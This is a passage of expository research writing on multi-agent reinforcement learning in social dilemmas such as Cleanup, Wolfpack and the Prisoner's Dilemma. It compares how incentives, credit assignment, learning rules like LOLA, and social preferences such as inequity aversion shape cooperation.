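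Five agents share a map with an orchard and a separate river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning the river. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the river. Each episode begins with the river just past this point, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans some of the waste.

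To clean, an agent has to leave the orchard, walk to the river and fire a cleaning beam at the waste. This takes time but carries no other penalty, unlike in Gallego's version of the game. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares, so an agent at the river may not see the apples that grow because of its work.

Agents can also fine each other with a beam. A hit reduces the firing agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, while a miss has no penalty. Because the target stays in the game, an agent could gain from fining only if a free-rider learned from the fine to clean, and Hughes and colleagues point out that punishment does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

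### Who gains from cleaning

In the Schelling diagram that Hughes and colleagues measured for Cleanup, an agent earned more when everyone cooperated than when nobody did or when it cooperated alone. But a free-rider among four cleaners earned more than a fifth cleaner would have, so the dilemma comes from greed. Unlike in the five-agent payoff example given earlier, where an agent did better not to clean whatever the others did, an agent in Cleanup does better by free-riding only if enough others clean, because otherwise there are no apples to eat.

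*SocialJax* found the same pattern in its version, where apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. If three others already clean, a fourth agent does best to stay in the orchard. If only two others clean, apples grow only if a third agent joins them, so that agent may do better to clean. If nobody else cleans, an agent that cleans alone produces no apples. A game like this can have one equilibrium in which nobody cleans and others in which just enough agents do.

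### What selfish agents learn

In *SocialJax*, selfish agents trained with PPO and rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves ended with a return of 0 ± 0. They cleaned about 9 river tiles, compared with about 110 for agents that all received the same reward. This is even worse than in Harvest, where selfish agents stripped the orchard but still had a return of about 70.

Hughes and colleagues found in 2018 that agents trained with A3C, an older policy-gradient method, also failed to reach a good outcome for the group. Later findings are broadly similar. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states that most multi-agent learning algorithms do not cooperate in Cleanup at all. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that selfish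 agents did worst of all the types it compared in a two-agent version of the game.

### Incentive or credit assignment

One explanation for the failure is the agents' incentives. An agent that cleans the river loses time it could spend collecting apples, while all five agents can eat the apples that result. An agent may therefore get more reward by leaving the cleaning to others, even if it has learned how cleaning affects apple growth.

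The other explanation is credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions led to a reward. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans gets no reward until apples have grown and it has walked back to eat them. By then it has taken many other actions, and its co-players may have cleaned too. The agent might never learn that cleaning led to the apples, even if cleaning would increase its total reward.

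A rule from McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, shows how weak the connection can be. If F is the polluted share of the river, a spot in the orchard grows an apple at each step with probability

0.03 × (0.32 − F) / 0.32

and no apples grow when F is 0.32 or more. New waste appears with probability 0.5 per step, but only while F is below 0.32.

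As an invented example, suppose the river has 100 squares and the orchard 100 spots, the agents eat apples as soon as they appear, and each shot of the cleaning beam clears one square. With the river at the threshold, one shot lets the orchard grow about 0.09 apples per step, and new waste undoes the work after 2 steps on average, so the shot produces about 0.19 apples for the whole group. An agent that fires 32 shots at scattered moments produces 6 apples in total.

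If the agent fires all 32 shots in a row, it brings the waste down to 16 squares below the threshold, because new waste replaces about half of what it clears. The waste then takes another 32 steps to return to the threshold. Over these 64 steps the orchard grows an average of 0.75 apples per step, or 48 in all, which is eight times as many as the same number of scattered shots would produce. An untrained agent that fires at random will mostly experience scattered cleaning, which earns almost nothing, so it has little reason to try sustained cleaning.

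Giving all agents a common reward helps separate the two explanations. Each agent gains from every apple, whoever eats it, so it has no reason to leave useful work undone. A common reward should therefore solve the problem if incentives are the only cause. It should help little if agents cannot learn what cleaning does, and it may even make learning harder because each agent's reward now also depends on what everyone else does.

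*SocialJax* ran this test and also tried intermediate versions in which a co-player's apple was worth only a fraction as much to an agent as its own.

| Value of a co-player's apple, relative to one's own | Return in Cleanup |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 ± 87 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 ± 410 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 ± 90 |

The jump from 0 to 970 is good evidence that incentives matter. The river, delay and learning algorithm were the same, and the agents learned to clean once they benefited from everyone's apples. But incentives cannot explain why the return was highest at 0.5. A common reward makes each agent's objective the same as the group's total, so if learning were easy, no other setting should beat it. *SocialJax* suggests that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier. With a common reward, an agent receives as much for idling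 while others work as for working, so it gets a weak signal about its own contribution.

Another result from the suite supports this. Agents trained with VDN, which learns from the team's total reward, had no selfish reason to avoid the river, yet they cleaned only about 14 tiles, hardly more than the selfish agents did.

Hughes and colleagues tested timing directly, but with inequity-averse agents rather than selfish ones. These agents' objective included a penalty for having recently earned more than their co-players. A free-rider incurred the penalty soon after eating, and groups of these agents learned to clean. When the researchers delayed the penalty, it no longer helped. The delay should matter little to an agent that already knows the consequences of its actions, so the result suggests that the agents needed a prompt signal to learn. It does not establish that selfish agents would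 clean if their apples arrived sooner.

Training a lone agent would be another useful test, because it removes the opportunity to free-ride but keeps the delay. The river would have to be small enough for one agent to manage. In *SocialJax*, a lone agent would fail even if it knew exactly what to do, because it takes three agents to make apples grow. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) used a 10 by 10 map that every agent could see in full, and a map of that size might suit the test better.

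*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) isolated the incentive differently. One of its two agents started in the river and the other near the apples. If the first agent cleaned the river and then walked to the apples, the game was likely to end before it reached one. Without a share in the other agent's reward, the first agent had no reason to clean, and the total reward stayed very low.

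Rewarding agents for cleaning is much less informative, because the reward both makes cleaning worthwhile and arrives immediately, so it would work under either explanation. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) added a small reward of this kind because agents otherwise took far longer to learn to clean.

### How people play Cleanup

McKee and colleagues tested a version of the game on 120 participants from a university psychology department, in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players could identify each other and seven in which they could not, with half the groups starting with each condition. An episode lasted 2,000 steps, or about two minutes. Participants earned £15 plus a bonus of up to £30, at half a penny per point.

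In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked alike, and each person saw only their own bar. Players could also fine each other with a "ticket" that took 4 points from the sender and 40 from the recipient.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues report the averages from this experiment, along with those of learning agents in a computer model of it.

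| Group | Condition | Points per group | Steps spent cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Identifiable | 1,227 | 396 |
| People | Anonymous | 982 | 337 |
| Model agents | Identifiable | 604 | 422 |
| Model agents | Anonymous | 339 | 299 |

The 2025 paper concludes that anonymity "destroys" cooperation, which seems too strong. Anonymous groups of people cleaned 15 per cent less and earned 20 per cent less, but they still cleaned enough to keep the apples growing, whereas selfish agents in *SocialJax* earned nothing.

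The model agents' objective combined apples with a concern for reputation, which penalized them heavily for cleaning less than the group's average and slightly for cleaning more. In the anonymous condition, they received no information about cleaning by agents more than 9 squares away. Their earnings fell by 44 per cent, so the model matched the direction of the human result but greatly exaggerated its size.

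By the end of training, the reputation penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues infer that the penalties mainly encouraged agents to explore, which led them to discover cleaning. This would fit the credit-assignment explanation, but the penalties could also have been small because agents changed their behaviour to avoid them.

### What people had that the agents lacked

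Before the experiment, six tutorials taught the human participants how to move, collect apples, remove the "dirt" and issue tickets, and explained how dirt affects apple growth. Participants therefore did not have to discover what cleaning does, which removed most of the credit-assignment problem. As one would expect, groups did not improve significantly between their first and last episodes in either condition. A fairer comparison with untrained agents would give people the controls and the score but no explanation of the river.

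The human players also had easier conditions than the model agents. Their apples grew at the maximum rate until 30 per cent of the river was polluted, and stopped growing only at 60 per cent. For the agents, apple growth slowed as soon as any waste appeared and stopped at 32 per cent. Human episodes also began with a clean river and a full orchard. The points that people and agents earned are therefore not directly comparable.

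The incentives were also milder. McKee and colleagues classed anyone who cleaned for fewer than 76 steps in an episode as a defector and calculated the average number of apples each type collected:

- A cooperator in a group of cooperators collected 372.
- A defector in a group of defectors collected 110.
- A lone cooperator collected 150.
- A lone defector collected 466.

In Cleanup, a player gains 93 apples by defecting when the others cooperate, but gains 40 by cooperating when the others defect, which is the payoff pattern of Chicken. So a selfish player who understood the game would still clean if nobody else did.

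People also lost few apples by cleaning, on average. Each step a person cleaned above the group's average was associated with collecting 0.97 fewer apples relative to the group's average harvest. Each extra step in the group's average cleaning was associated with 3.69 more apples per person. If these correlations are causal, we can roughly estimate what happens when one person in a group of five cleans for 5 extra steps. The group's average rises by 1 step, which brings everyone 3.69 more apples. The cleaner is now 4 steps further above the average and loses 3.88 apples, for a net loss of 0.19. Each of the others is 1 step further below the average and gains 4.66 apples in total. The cleaner's true loss could well be higher, because groups that cleaned more may also have been better at the game in general.

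People probably cared what others thought of them, too. On a seven-point scale, they rated their concern about how others saw their cleaning at 4.03 in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. Reputation and tickets are both plausible reasons for the difference in behaviour, since players who can see who is shirking also know whom to fine. The experiment changed both at once, and Hughes, Zhu and colleagues do not claim that reputation must be the cause.

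### Taking turns and taking roles

A group that cleans the river can divide the work by taking turns or by splitting the river into territories. Both people and model agents took turns more and were less territorial when they could identify each other. Groups that took turns also earned more.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than dividing the river into territories. A cleaner's return to the orchard is a reliable cue for another player to go, because the river will soon fill up if nobody does. Five agents moving at random are very unlikely to stay in separate stretches of river long enough to learn that territories work. This explanation seems reasonable for the agents, but for people it rests on a guess about habits they bring from other video games.

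Agents with other objectives settled into fixed roles. Hughes and colleagues found that two of five inequity-averse agents consistently did large amounts of cleaning. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* ran each method ten times with pairs of agents. Most pairs trained with one baseline method split into a cleaner, which removed most of the waste, and a free-rider, which ate almost all the apples. These pairs did better than the paper's selfish agents, but a high total does not measure how unequally they shared it.

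The reputation objective penalises an agent for cleaning less than average, so one could expect its agents to avoid permanent roles. They could have shared the work equally by taking turns or by keeping territories, depending on which was easier to learn.

### Free-riding without learning to free-ride

An agent that never learns to clean in Cleanup is a free-rider from the start, whereas an agent that never learns to attack in Gathering leaves its rival alone. The free-rider may have learned that others will do the cleaning, or it may not have learned that the river matters. It stays in the orchard in both cases.

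This makes the selfish agents' zero return harder to interpret than a high rate of fire in Gathering. Frequent, accurate attacks are evidence that an agent has learned from its reward, but a dirty river could mean either that all five agents learned to free-ride or that they failed to learn the task. To tell which, researchers could take agents that had already learned to clean under a common reward, then reward each one only for its own apples. If the agents stopped cleaning, the change in incentive would be the likely cause. If they continued, the original selfish agents had probably never discovered cleaning.

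Language models offer a less controlled version of this comparison, because they can read the rules before they play. In *OpenSocialJax*, several models cleaned at first but cleaned less in later trials, sometimes after explicitly deciding to rely on others.

### Predicting who cleans

The objective (level 1) is a reward of 1 per apple and includes nothing about the river. A forecaster who also knows the rules and assumes that enough co-players clean (level 2) can easily predict free-riding. This prediction holds for a wide range of co-players, much like the prediction that agents will attack when apples are scarce.

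If the co-players never clean, the prediction depends on how the river works in each version of the game. In the human version, an agent would do better to clean. In *SocialJax*, a lone cleaner achieves nothing, so an agent has no reason to leave the orchard. One agent's objective therefore does not imply that a whole group will starve. Even at level 3, starvation may be only one of several equilibria. Starvation is the likely outcome because untrained agents act randomly and clean too little and too irregularly for anyone to profit, but that argument belongs to level 4.

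Predicting which agents will clean is even harder. If a group of five identical agents needs two cleaners, there are ten possible pairs and no reason to expect one over another. Unequal starting positions can determine who cleans, as when one agent starts in the river and another among the apples. Otherwise, a forecaster has to know which agents happened to learn to clean first.

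## How the learning process changes the outcome when rewards do not

In Cleanup, it was hard to tell whether agents left the river dirty because of their incentives or because they never learned what cleaning does. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues studied the effect of learning more directly by changing only the learner while keeping each game and its rewards the same. They used Gathering and a hunting game, Wolfpack. One of their changes made agents more selfish in one game and less selfish in the other.

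### Hunting alone or together

In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) chase a third player (the prey) around a grid. A hunt succeeds when either wolf touches the prey. If the other wolf is within a set distance, the capture radius, both wolves receive the team reward. Otherwise, only the wolf that made the capture receives a reward, the smaller lone reward. The larger team reward reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

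Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves inside the radius at each capture. This number rose when the team reward was larger and when the radius was wider. The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. In one, they found each other first and then hunted as a pair. In the other, the wolf that found the prey waited beside it for its partner.

The payoff matrices that Leibo and colleagues measured in Wolfpack included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts. A toy model with invented numbers shows how one set of rules can produce all three. Suppose a lone capture is worth 1. A wolf that hunts alone makes a capture every 10 steps, while two wolves that wait for each other need 20. Two lone hunters stay apart and make half the captures each. If a wolf that waits for its partner meets one that doesn't, the impatient wolf makes a capture every 10 steps, and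 the other is close enough to share it with probability q. Each wolf's reward over 100 steps is then:

| Team reward | q | Both wait (R) | Both hunt alone (P) | Only one to wait (S) | Only one to hunt alone (T) | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 12 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 13 | Chicken |
| 3 | 0.1 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 12 | Stag Hunt |

A wider radius raises q. When q is 0.3, a wolf with an impatient partner earns more by following it than by hunting alone, so the game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken. When the team reward is 3 and q is low, a wolf with a patient partner earns the most by being patient too.

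### Three changes to the learner

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the games. By default, each agent had a small network, a discount factor of 0.99, and a store of its latest 100,000 steps of experience, from which it drew random samples for learning. They compared different discount factors, two network sizes, and stores of 100,000 and 1 million steps, which hold the last 100 and 1,000 episodes. Defection meant firing the beam in Gathering and capturing the prey alone in Wolfpack.

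| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

The discount factor affects behavior in Gathering because an attack brings extra apples only later, as in the earlier toy model.

Leibo and colleagues offer no such explanation for Wolfpack, where wolves with a higher discount factor hunted alone more often. A simple calculation suggests they should be more willing to wait for a partner. A wolf beside the prey can take a reward of 1 now or wait for its partner and get 2. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worthwhile if the partner arrives within 68 steps, but at γ = 0.9 it has to arrive within 6. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that a quick capture may let the next hunt start sooner, and later hunts also count for more when γ is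 high.

According to Leibo and colleagues, a larger store of experience matters because it gives an agent more examples of how the other player behaves. In Wolfpack, this helps the wolves learn to coordinate. In Gathering, they argue, it helps an agent more with dodging the beam than with aiming it. This is plausible, but if the agents had fired more, one could just as easily have said that extra experience improves their aim.

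The account of network size is more convincing because it explains both games in the same way. The policy that is harder to learn needs the larger network. In Gathering, attacking is harder than collecting apples peacefully because the agent has to aim at a moving rival that it could otherwise almost ignore. Hunting as a team in Wolfpack is harder than chasing the prey alone because the agent has to track its partner as well as the prey.

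Leibo and colleagues gave this account after seeing the result, but new experiments could test it. If aiming is what requires the larger network, a much wider beam in Gathering should shrink the difference between small and large networks. Larger networks may also simply learn faster, in which case the difference would fade if the small networks were trained for longer.

### Why the payoff matrix is not enough

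Suppose Gathering and Wolfpack, under some settings, both had the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4). A theorist who knew only these numbers would have to make the same forecast for both games, including how larger networks would behave. The forecast would be wrong for at least one game, because the payoff matrix doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that anyone modelling a real dilemma has to decide whether it is more like Gathering or Wolfpack. Learners will tend to find cooperation first in a dilemma like Gathering, where it is the easy policy, and defection first in one like Wolfpack. Modellers cannot capture this difference by adjusting the payoffs.

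The learner can affect an empirical payoff matrix, because the entries are averages from games between trained policies. An agent with a larger network might aim better and so get a higher T. Measuring a new matrix for each network size could therefore capture part of the difference, but researchers would have to train the agents first, and the forecast would no longer be based only on the rewards and rules.

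### Learning that anticipates learning

Changing the learning rule can have a much larger effect than changing the size of a network. An independent learner improves its policy as if its co-player's policy were fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a learning rule that accounts for how an agent's own behaviour affects what its co-player learns.

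Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary ("naive") learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after its co-player has taken one naive learning step of size η. This adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

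The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes. The last factor measures how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

For an example, take a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the prison terms as negative payoffs (R = −1, P = −2, S = −3, T = 0). Agent 1 copies its co-player's last move with probability m and otherwise defects. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q. Their average payoffs per round are:

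- V₁ = −2 + 2q − mq
- V₂ = −2 + 2mq − q

V₁ changes with m at a rate of −q, so a naive agent 1 learns to copy less. V₂ changes with q at a rate of 2m − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate only if agent 1 copies it more than half the time. LOLA adds the term η × (2 − m) × 2 to agent 1's gradient. At m = q = 0.5, the naive gradient is −0.5 and the added term is 3η. With η = 0.3, the sum is +0.4, so a LOLA agent learns to copy more, although its payoffs are the same as the naive agent's.

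Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 of constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their policies matched tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive one, it earned −1.28 and the naive agent earned −1.54, both better than the −1.98 average in naive pairs.

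LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where two agents on a grid each gain 1 for taking any coin, but lose 2 when the other agent takes a coin of their colour. Naive learners took every coin they could. When LOLA agents had direct access to their co-player's θ, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate θ from the co-player's behaviour.

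LOLA's assumption that the co-player is a naive learner is also false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) shows that an agent's training partners also affect the outcome. Its experiments used CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4 by 5 grid. Learning-aware agents shaped their partners' learning when they trained only with naive learners, but learned to cooperate when they trained with a mixture of naive and learning-aware agents.

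### Adapting within a single episode

In that work, naive and learning-aware agents are separate types. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) combined the two roles in one agent. Its network has a memory of the whole episode, so the agent can work out what kind of co-player it faces and adjust its behaviour without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Ordinary training changes the weights between episodes.

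The agents played 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma per episode (R = 1, P = 0, S = −1, T = 2). They played half their episodes against another learning agent and half against players with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of player they faced.

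Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other, both with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and with a new method that plans using a learned model of the game. When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each episode who their co-player was, the agents ended in mutual defection. Removing the fixed players instead had the same result. The game's payoffs were unchanged in both cases.

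To explain this, Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed players. It learned to identify its co-player during an episode and switch to a best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it behaved so that the frozen agent found it worthwhile to cooperate, then took the larger share of the reward.
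3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each one's attempts to make the other cooperate pushed both towards cooperation.

The explanation is persuasive because each step was tested separately. But neither of the two changes that led to defection altered the learning algorithm. One changed what the agents observed and the other changed whom they met, so both could be called changes to the environment. The payoff table stayed the same in every case, so it cannot account for the difference.

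### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Another method makes no assumptions about how the co-player learns. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, an agent never sees its co-player's reward. It learns to predict how the co-player will respond to each of its possible actions, then uses its own value estimates to judge how good the result is for the co-player, as if the two had swapped places. It multiplies this value by a weight α and adds it to its own value for the action.

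In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, an ordinary agent that expects its co-player to cooperate would get 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so it defects. With α = 1, the augmented values are 3 + 3 = 6 for cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 for defecting, so it cooperates. If it expects the co-player to defect, the values are 0 + 4 = 4 for cooperating and 1 + 1 = 2 for defecting, so it still cooperates.

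An agent like this is easy to exploit. Against a selfish agent trained with PPO, it earned 0.7 per round and the PPO agent earned 3.7. The full method therefore includes a second, hostile policy, for which the agent subtracts the co-player's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its co-player's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, it uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperating.

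The table gives the two players' combined reward per round when both learn at the same time. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gains an extra 2 and the other loses 2.

| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO agent and switching agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 ± 0 | 5.99 ± 0.02 | 6 |
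| Stag Hunt | 4 ± 0 | 7.98 ± 0.04 | 8 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 14 ± 4 | 16.8 ± 2.9 | 20 |

The PPO agent had the same reward and learning rule in both columns, but it learned to cooperate only with the switching agent. The evidence is strong for the first two games and weaker for the third, where the ranges overlap. Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, where the hostile policy relied heavily on zapping. A PPO agent paired with the switching agent cleaned somewhat more, but total reward was 16 ± 2, compared with 18 ± 5 when its partner always cooperated.

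It is debatable whether this method leaves the agent's objective unchanged. The agent learns its values only from its own reward, but its policy maximises a sum that the paper describes as a crude approximation of both players' welfare. Maximising this sum is close to giving the agent a social preference. The swap also requires both players to have the same actions and similar incentives, and the method so far handles only two players.

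Agents can miss the best outcome even when they are trained on a common objective. In the same paper, QMIX, an algorithm that trains agents on their combined reward, failed to reach the best outcome in all three of these games.

### Newer algorithms in the older games

*SocialJax* allows a broader comparison, with nine environments that include Cleanup and three Harvest maps. It leaves out Gathering and Wolfpack, so it doesn't test the 2017 findings on network size, but it does show how different algorithms behave when every agent's objective is the group's total reward. MAPPO is a version of PPO trained with a central network that receives every agent's observations, and VDN represents the team's value as the sum of a separate value for each agent. The last column gives selfish PPO agents for comparison.

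| Behaviour measured | PPO, common reward | MAPPO, common reward | VDN, common reward | PPO, own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River tiles cleaned in Cleanup | 110 | 134 | 14 | 9 |
| Gold mined in Coop Mining | 522 | 571 | 285 | 298 |
| Tokens received in Gift Refinement | 28.4 | 20.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Apples left in Harvest (open map) | 23.7 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 0.9 |

In Coop Mining, two to four agents must dig at nearly the same time to mine gold, while an agent can mine the less valuable iron alone. In Gift Refinement, tokens triple when an agent gives them away. In both games, and in Cleanup, the VDN agents behaved much like selfish ones although they had no selfish motive. *SocialJax* attributes VDN's poor results in the harder games to its simple sum, which cannot represent complicated interactions between agents. In Harvest, the choice of algorithm made little difference, perhaps because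 leaving apples on the trees takes less coordination.

Among selfish agents, the clearest case of the algorithm changing the outcome is still Harvest, where Caftory and colleagues found that agents with deep Q-networks recovered from depletion and PPO agents did not. By contrast, *SocialJax* found essentially identical training curves for PPO agents that shared one network and PPO agents that each had their own. This makes it less likely that sharing a network kept the paper's Harvest agents from learning to guard territory.

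### Different runs of the same program

Outcomes can vary between training runs even when the game, the rewards and the algorithm are the same. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the random choices during training.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports five runs of the Coin Game with different seeds, in which a planner gave the two learners extra rewards to encourage cooperation. After 250,000 episodes, some pairs cooperated only slightly. In one run, a learner did much worse than the average of 0 that two agents would get by grabbing every coin. Results also varied by seed when Weis and colleagues trained two A2C extortionists against each other. The pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

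Results seem to vary less between runs when agents fail to cooperate than when they succeed. In the 50 runs of Foerster and colleagues, naive policy-gradient learners averaged −1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.00, while LOLA agents trained with policy gradients averaged −1.17 with a standard deviation of 0.34. In *SocialJax*, the standard deviation of selfish agents' returns was 0 in Cleanup and on the open Harvest map, but 340 under the best-performing reward scheme in Cleanup. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that selfish independent learners will do badly in these games, but less confident about how well a method that promotes cooperation will do in any one run.

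Published results may also understate the variation. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) used networks with 128 units because they gave more consistent results than networks with 64. This is a sensible way to make an effect easier to detect, but it leaves out learners whose behaviour is harder to predict.

### Would a perfect learner reach the same outcome?

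One could object that these are all effects of imperfect learning. With a large enough network and enough training, each agent would find a best response to the others, so the group would be in equilibrium. The details of the learning process would then no longer matter.

This is probably right in some cases. If small networks attack less in Gathering only because they can't aim, larger networks or longer training should remove the difference. Both kinds of agent should then end up attacking where the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The objection also partly applies to the results of Weis and colleagues. Their game always lasts 100 rounds, so an agent always does better by defecting in the last round. Perfectly rational players would expect this, defect in the round before as well, and by the same reasoning defect from the start. Weis's team used 100 rounds to approximate an endless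 game and considered that long enough for small networks, but more capable agents might anticipate the end.

But a perfect learner can end up in any equilibrium, and many of these games have several. In the Stag Hunt above, the two PPO agents' combined reward of 4 comes from the equilibrium in which both forage alone. Neither agent could earn more by changing only its own behavior, because an agent that hunts the stag alone loses reward. The pair with the switching agent reached the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag.

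Foerster and colleagues point out that the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many equilibria. In one, both players always defect, and in another, both play tit-for-tat, provided they care enough about the future. With the paper's prison-term payoffs and discount factor of 0.96, a player who keeps cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner averages −1 per round, after adjusting for discounting. Always defecting gives −1.92, and alternating between defection and cooperation gives about −1.47. A perfect learner would therefore keep cooperating with this partner but defect against one who always defects, and more training would not change either result.

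Which equilibrium learners reach depends on where they start and how they change. Suppose a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lasts 20 rounds on average and pays 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. If a population contains only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, and players gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more, tit-for-tat takes over from any starting share above about 5 per cent. Yet *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained policy-gradient agents in a game of this kind, and they learned to cooperate reliably only when cooperating was the better choice whatever the other player did. This is probably because untrained agents don't reciprocate. If a partner's moves don't depend on an agent's own, the agent always earns more by defecting, so both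 agents may learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. The paper notes that evolutionary processes can reliably produce cooperation with similar sets of strategies.

Some learners fail to settle even when there is only one equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners reached it in none of their 50 runs. More data would not have helped, because the learners already calculated the exact effect of every change to their policies. LOLA agents played the equilibrium 98.8 per cent of the time.

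## Agents whose objectives take others into account

In Gathering and Wolfpack, agents with larger networks behaved differently even though every reward stayed the same. Researchers have also kept the game the same and changed each agent's objective by adding a social preference, a term that depends on how well its co-players do. According to premise 2 of the argument from objectives to outcomes, the objective and the environment determine what an agent will do. If so, a forecaster who knows the game and the exact term added should be able to predict its effect.

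### Penalties for having less and for having more

The best-known preference of this kind is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal results. Hughes and colleagues adapted it in 2018 from a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999. An agent's reward becomes:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over the co-players. The formula subtracts two penalties from rᵢ. The weight α (no longer the learning rate) sets the penalty for having less than others, and β sets the penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt.

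Suppose five agents have rewards of 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The richest agent is 6 ahead of each of the other four, a total of 24. With β = 0.5 it loses 0.5/4 × 24 = 3 and is left with 7. Each of the others is 6 behind one agent, so with α = 0.5 it loses 0.5/4 × 6 = 0.75 and is left with 3.25.

In a game with many steps, two agents seldom eat at the same moment, and a step-by-step comparison would make whoever had just eaten look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

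eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

The discount factor γ and a second number λ together determine how quickly past rewards decay in the agent's running total. With γλ = 0.95, an apple adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it and still contributes 0.6 ten steps later. The penalty applies at every step, so a small weight β can have a large effect. If the agent's co-players eat nothing, one apple's contributions add up to 20 over time. At β = 0.05, the resulting penalties add up to 1, ignoring discounting, which cancels the reward from the apple. With γλ = 0.98, they would add up to 2.5, and the agent would do better not to eat.

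Hughes and colleagues first tested the preference for equal rewards in small games with two agents in separate rooms, one of which has a button. In one game, the button moves the agent's uneaten apples to the other room. In another, it destroys the apples of a neighbour who started with twice as many. Selfish agents pressed neither button. Agents with the penalty for having more gave apples away, and agents with the penalty for having less destroyed their neighbour's apples, although this earned them nothing. These results were predictable from the formula because the neighbour cannot respond.

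### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Each penalty worked well in only one of the larger games. In Cleanup, the agents that learned to clean were those penalized for having more than others. An agent that is ahead can reduce this penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the others to eat. The penalty for having less did not help in this game.

In Harvest the pattern was reversed. The penalty for having more helped only a little even when all five agents had it, while the penalty for having less helped much more when just one agent had it. That agent fined those who overharvested, and the group's harvest became sustainable. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the policing no longer worked.

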